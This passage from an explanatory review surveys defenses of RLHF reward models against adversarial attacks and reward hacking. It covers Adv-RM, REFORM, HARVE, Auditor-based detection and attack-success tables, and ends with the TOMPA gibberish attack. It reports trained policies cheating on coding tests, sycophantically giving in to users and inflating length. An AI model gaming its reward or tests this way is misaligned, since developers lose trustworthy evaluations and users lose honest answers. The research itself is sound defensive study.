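2. Pair each attack with an SFT answer to the same prompt that the reward model scores above average. Label the SFT answer as preferred and the attack as rejected.
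3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch with the usual loss.
4. Attack the new reward model and start again.

The team stopped after two rounds because the attacker no longer succeeded. Nobody checks the new labels by hand, because the team assumes that nearly every attack is a bad answer. If only 80% were, about the rate human annotators confirmed for the two NVIDIA reward models, a fifth of the new training pairs would have false or meaningless labels.

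Adv-RM mainly made training more stable. Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on real preference data and had three judges score them throughout training. With the Adv-RM reward model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a standard one. In the synthetic set-up, Adv-RM raised the policy's best gold reward only a little. The method therefore mostly helps developers who don't already know when to stop training.

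The change barely affected the overall RewardBench score, which rose from 83.3 to 84.0. It improved the score on difficult chat questions (61.2 to 64.0) and slightly lowered it on ordinary ones (97.2 to 96.1). The team had used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so a difference this small means little.

Adding about 1,000 attacks gave the best policies, and going beyond that made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adding more caused overfitting because the attacks resemble one another. This fits their earlier finding that the attacker tended to discover one characteristic weakness in each reward model, such as a high score for text without punctuation.

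The defense also triples the compute required. An ordinary run takes 224 GPU hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round adds 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

A method that needs much less compute came close to Adv-RM. *RRM* (2024), short for robust reward model, creates new comparisons by pairing an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. It needs no attacker, lengthens only the reward model's training, and could be used together with Adv-RM. Bukharin and colleagues tried adding two, three and five times the original amount of data with such comparisons and found RRM "quite a strong baseline", though policy training was still much more stable with Adv-RM.

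Borrowed answers never fooled the standard reward model when the team tried them as attacks, so RRM's training must have helped in some way other than teaching the model to reject them. One plausible explanation is that a borrowed answer is often as long and polished as the answer it competes with, so the reward model can't use length or polish to tell them apart and has to learn whether an answer fits its prompt. Shen and colleagues' contrast items work on the same principle.

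### Letting a reward model guide the search for its own errors

Adv-RM relies on a second reward model, so it misses errors that both models share. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, a method that needs only one. REFORM sets in advance whether an answer will be good or bad, then uses the reward model's scores to steer the writing toward a low score for a good answer or a high score for a bad one.

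To produce a good answer that scores badly, REFORM starts from a policy already trained on the human preferences. At each position it takes the k tokens to which the policy gives the highest probability, adds each one to the text so far, and has the reward model score the result. It keeps the token with the lowest value of

r(x, text so far + token) − α log π(token).

The second term keeps the text fluent. Suppose one token would bring the score to 1.0 and has a probability of 50%, while another would bring it to 0.6 but has a probability of 1%. With α = 0.2, the values are 1.14 and 1.52, so REFORM takes the first token, although the second lowers the score more. (The preprint prints a plus sign before α, which would favor improbable words and is probably a mistake.)

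To generate bad answers that score well, the method uses a policy trained on the same comparisons with every label reversed, and at each step keeps the token with the highest r + α log π. The reward model therefore has to score unfinished answers, although it was trained only on complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that this is theoretically imperfect but note that it worked in earlier research.

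They rewrote only the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model was most confidently right, because their earlier work had found that such pairs influence training most. They kept the rewritten answers that reversed the ranking, added them to the training data with the correct labels, and trained a new reward model on the combined data. In the larger of their two datasets, which covers harmful and harmless answers, 5% is about 3,750 pairs.

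To test robustness, Llama 3 70B was used to alter the test answers in four ways: padding them, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes lowered the share of pairs ranked correctly by less for the REFORM model than for the standard model, though not when harmful words were capitalized. On unaltered pairs, the REFORM model did slightly worse, at 62.7% against 63.3% on one dataset and 67.0% against 68.8% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the gaps were 3 and 9 pairs.

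The published version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), adds a 14-billion-parameter model and reports an average robustness improvement of 35% to 45%. The abstract doesn't define this figure, but going by the preprint's measure, it most likely means that the loss of accuracy under alteration shrank by that proportion. For example, if an alteration lowered a standard model's accuracy by 20 points, it would lower the REFORM model's by 11 to 13 points.

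Policies trained with the REFORM model were about as good as, or slightly better than, those trained with the standard one under best-of-16 sampling, PPO and DPO. However, the four alterations are a mild test, because they are fixed in advance and nobody searched for new weaknesses in the retrained model. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim universal robustness, and they doubt that any method could generate every possible failure as text.

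### Does resistance carry over to other attacks?

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out that neither RRM's developers nor Adv-RM's had tried standard attacks on their reward models. Tamber et al. trained reward models in several ways, then ran a new search for attacks on each one.

They used a 3-billion-parameter reward model and 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. An attack edits a wrong answer step by step until it outscores the right one. At every step the search scores 256 candidate edits and keeps the best 16 texts, for up to 512 steps. That allows as many as 131,000 scores for a single wrong answer. They compared four attacks:

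- typing errors, such as swapped letters and duplicated words
- token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, which require its weights
- word swaps proposed by a language model that fills in blanks, which read more naturally
- a random sentence inserted into the right answer, which counts as a success if the score rises at all

Most of the defenses add a penalty to the usual loss. For typing errors, token swaps and inserted sentences, the penalty grows with the square of any score increase from the manipulation, and is zero if the score stays the same or falls. Paraphrase training penalizes any difference in score between an answer and its rewording, as Wu and colleagues did. Embedding noise, known as projected gradient descent, instead nudges the numbers that represent each token in whichever direction most increases the loss, and the model then trains on the nudged input too.

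The table gives each attack's success rate and, in brackets, the average number of edits, with failures counted as 512.

| Training | Typing errors | Token swaps | Natural word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
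| Embedding noise | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The combined defense, which uses every method except paraphrases, works best overall. It nearly triples the number of edits that attacks using typing errors or token swaps need. Against natural word swaps, which none of the defenses trained on, it raised the number of edits by only 70%, and the attack still almost always succeeded. Resistance therefore carries over to an attack not seen in training, but it is weaker.

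Training on paraphrases helped Wu and colleagues' reward model against fixed rewordings but did almost nothing against an attack that searched for changes that would fool it. A defense can therefore pass a test of prepared changes and still fail against a search.

Protection against one attack carried over to others less well in rerankers, models that order search results by relevance. Training them on typing errors raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2% but lowered the number of token swaps needed to fool the models from 62 to 52. Tamber and colleagues conclude that defenses against edits don't reliably protect against insertions, or vice versa. Inserted sentences rarely worked on reward models even without this training, so that defense matters less for them.

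The high success rates partly reflect the size of the search, which Tamber and colleagues made large because the same models looked misleadingly robust under a smaller one. This is a reason for caution about Adv-RM's last round. An attacker may stop succeeding because no weaknesses remain or because the search was too short or of the wrong kind. Tamber and colleagues also count every edited answer as wrong, though an edit could occasionally correct the error, for example by replacing a wrong date with the right one.

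Training for robustness reduced accuracy only slightly, from 63.3% for the standard model to 62.9% for the combined model, averaged over two benchmarks. The combined model also led to slightly better policies. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies with both kinds of reward model, and Gemini 3 Flash compared their answers to 1,774 prompts. With a weak KL penalty, the policy trained with the combined model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. With a penalty twice as strong, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Both gaps are statistically significant, and the policy trained with the combined model also moved less from its starting point. But the policies trained with the standard reward model still beat the untrained one, so the experiment shows that the defense modestly improved quality, not that it prevented a collapse.

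### Errors that reward models share

The attacks in that study degrade text in ways that bear little resemblance to the usual failures of policies. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Adv-RM and other defenses on three common faults: giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, writing too much, and passing coding tests by cheating. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

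| Training of the policy | Gives in to the user | Length in tokens | Cheats on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO, standard reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO, ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO, Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO, standard reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

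Adv-RM removed about 60% of the increase in giving in to users, 72% of the increase in length and 39% of the increase in cheating. It helped, but only a little more than an ensemble did. Beigi and colleagues say this is because Adv-RM can't detect errors shared by reward models trained on the same preferences. They were comparing Adv-RM with their own method and may not have tuned Adv-RM as well as its developers would have.

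Their method trains two models against each other. The Hacker is a language model rewarded for high scores and for escaping detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer earned its score honestly. The Auditor learns from preferred answers in the original data and from Hacker answers that score suspiciously high. During ordinary policy training, the reward then becomes

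r(x, y) × A^γ.

With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. The rule works only with positive scores, because shrinking a negative score toward zero would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, as Adv-RM does with a different attacker. The retrained model did better than Adv-RM on all three faults but worse than the Auditor. They argue that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every answer during training. This difference is smaller than it sounds because the Auditor stops learning when policy training begins. The policy still faces a fixed scoring rule, although a better one.

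How well the Auditor works depends on the tasks it was trained on. The next table shows faults in policies trained with Auditors that had learned from different tasks.

| Auditor trained on | Gives in to the user | Length in tokens | Cheats on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Giving in to the user | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Cheating on tests | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
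| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An Auditor trained on length bias does nearly as well against sycophancy as one trained on sycophancy, but it removes only a small part of the cheating on tests. An Auditor trained on all three faults does almost as well as specialized ones, so broader training data is the obvious improvement, though it would still leave out any fault that nobody thought to include.

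### Editing the score instead of retraining

Retraining a reward model for every new weakness is slow. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing only the model's final weights, w, which turn an answer's embedding, h, into its score.

They first built a benchmark, RewardHackBench, of 1,203 pairs. Each pair contains a sound answer and an answer of nearly the same length and structure with one deliberately added flaw. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys prepared the questions and sound answers, GPT-5-mini added the flaws, and law students checked the pairs. The rest come from an older set of general questions.

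Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some did much worse on particular flaws. When the flawed answer omitted necessary caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the sound answer only 21.4% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter model 40.0%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 33.9% on one kind of false claim to authority. The result on caveats agrees with Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that admit uncertainty. Larger models were not consistently better, since the largest did worse on average than two much smaller ones.

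HARVE corrects a reward model as follows.

1. Choose the three or four kinds of flaw in the legal and policy pairs on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each kind, take the training pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher, and average the difference between h for the flawed answer and h for the sound one. This gives a direction.
3. Find the part of w that lies along these directions, and subtract α times that part from w.

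Suppose a reward model scores answers on two features, substance and confidence of tone, with weights w = (1, 2). A sound answer at (3, 1) scores 5, and a flawed one at (2, 2) scores 6. The difference between them is (−1, 1), and the part of w along it is (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting that part once gives w = (1.5, 1.5), and both answers score 6. Subtracting it 1.25 times gives about (1.63, 1.38), and the sound answer scores 6.25 while the flawed one scores 6. The multiple subtracted, α, therefore has to exceed 1 to rank the sound answer higher, and the best value was between 1.1 and 2.5 for all eight models.

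The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the eight models' published results. Fine-tuning used the same flawed pairs, mixed with five times as many ordinary pairs. RM-Bench is an older benchmark, used here in its hardest version.

| | Flaws chosen for correction | Other flaws | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
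| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

(In their text, Liu and colleagues give smaller average gains, of 21.1 points on the chosen flaws and 2.4 on RM-Bench, which don't match their own results for the individual models.)

HARVE raised accuracy by 24 points on the flaws it targeted and by one point on the others, where fine-tuning did better. Contrary to the paper's text, accuracy on the other flaws fell for three of the eight models. The gain on RM-Bench is larger, but one model accounts for about half of it. Liu and colleagues chose α partly from RM-Bench results, so RM-Bench isn't an independent test.

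With α above 1, the edited model penalizes the features of flawed answers. At α = 2.5, a flawed answer's lead of 1 point becomes a deficit of 1.5 points. If the feature is a lack of caveats, a policy trained on this reward might add more and more caveats, as Claude Mythos Preview did under an honesty reward. Liu and colleagues didn't train any policies, so they didn't test this.

### Making the score ignore irrelevant features

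Causal methods start by defining what a good score should depend on. For example, changing only an answer's length shouldn't change its score. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides these methods into those that weaken the influence of irrelevant features, RRM among them, and those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones.

The definition is hard to enforce because, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes, it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into the same response at length 50. The paper therefore requires only that scores be statistically independent of the irrelevant feature, which can be checked on existing data. This weaker condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a scorer gives 1 point to long answers about cooking and short answers about law, and 0 to the rest. If the two topics are equally common at every length,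 half the long answers and half the short ones score 1, so score and length are independent. But padding a short answer about cooking still raises its score from 0 to 1.

Yang and colleagues compute the score from only one part of the network's representation. They report that this modestly improved accuracy on unfamiliar data, from 83.0% to 85.6% on mathematics and from 59.7% to 62.3% on dialogue. The effect on policies was larger. After PPO with their reward model, the policy solved 89.6% of unfamiliar mathematics problems, compared with 83.1% after PPO with a standard reward model and 80.0% for the SFT model.

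Their results for a competing method, InfoRM, show that a defense can pass a planted-feature test and an accuracy test and still fail badly in training. InfoRM also tries to filter out information that is irrelevant to preference. In dialogue, the planted phrase lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points but InfoRM's by only 4.0. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, InfoRM's accuracy was 82.5%, almost the same as the standard model's. Yet the policy trained with it solved only 49.9% of those problems, far fewer than before training, while its reward kept rising. InfoRM did well in Beigi and colleagues' experiments, where the policy trained with it gave in to users 43.7% of the time, less often than with Adv-RM. Both teams ran InfoRM as a competitor, and tuning may explain part of the difference.

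### Attackers that adapt to the defense

The most demanding test is to attack the reward model again after the defense is in place, preferably with a method the defense didn't train on. Tamber and colleagues ran this test with such a method, and the natural word swaps still succeeded. Bukharin and colleagues attacked their retrained models again, but with the same method as before. REFORM and HARVE were tested only on answers prepared in advance. In the other experiments, the only new search against the defended model came from ordinary policy training. That search matters most for RLHF, but it is usually weaker than a dedicated attacker's.

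No published defense appears to have been tested against TOMPA, the attack that trains a policy through scrambled tokens until the reward model scores its gibberish above GPT-5's answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training on the attack's output as future work. That output would be easy to label without a judge, because gibberish is obviously a bad answer. The reward model would probably learn to reject that particular gibberish quickly.

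Zhang and colleagues found that TOMPA learns distinct patterns for different token mappings and different reward models, so a reward model trained to reject the gibberish from one mapping might still accept the gibberish from another. They tried only one random shuffle of each vocabulary, and nobody knows how many more patterns other shuffles would produce.

TOMPA needs only the final score, so an attacker could run it unchanged against any of these defenses, including an edited reward model or one whose scores an Auditor lowers. One pass through its training prompts uses fewer scores than Tamber and colleagues allowed for a single wrong answer.
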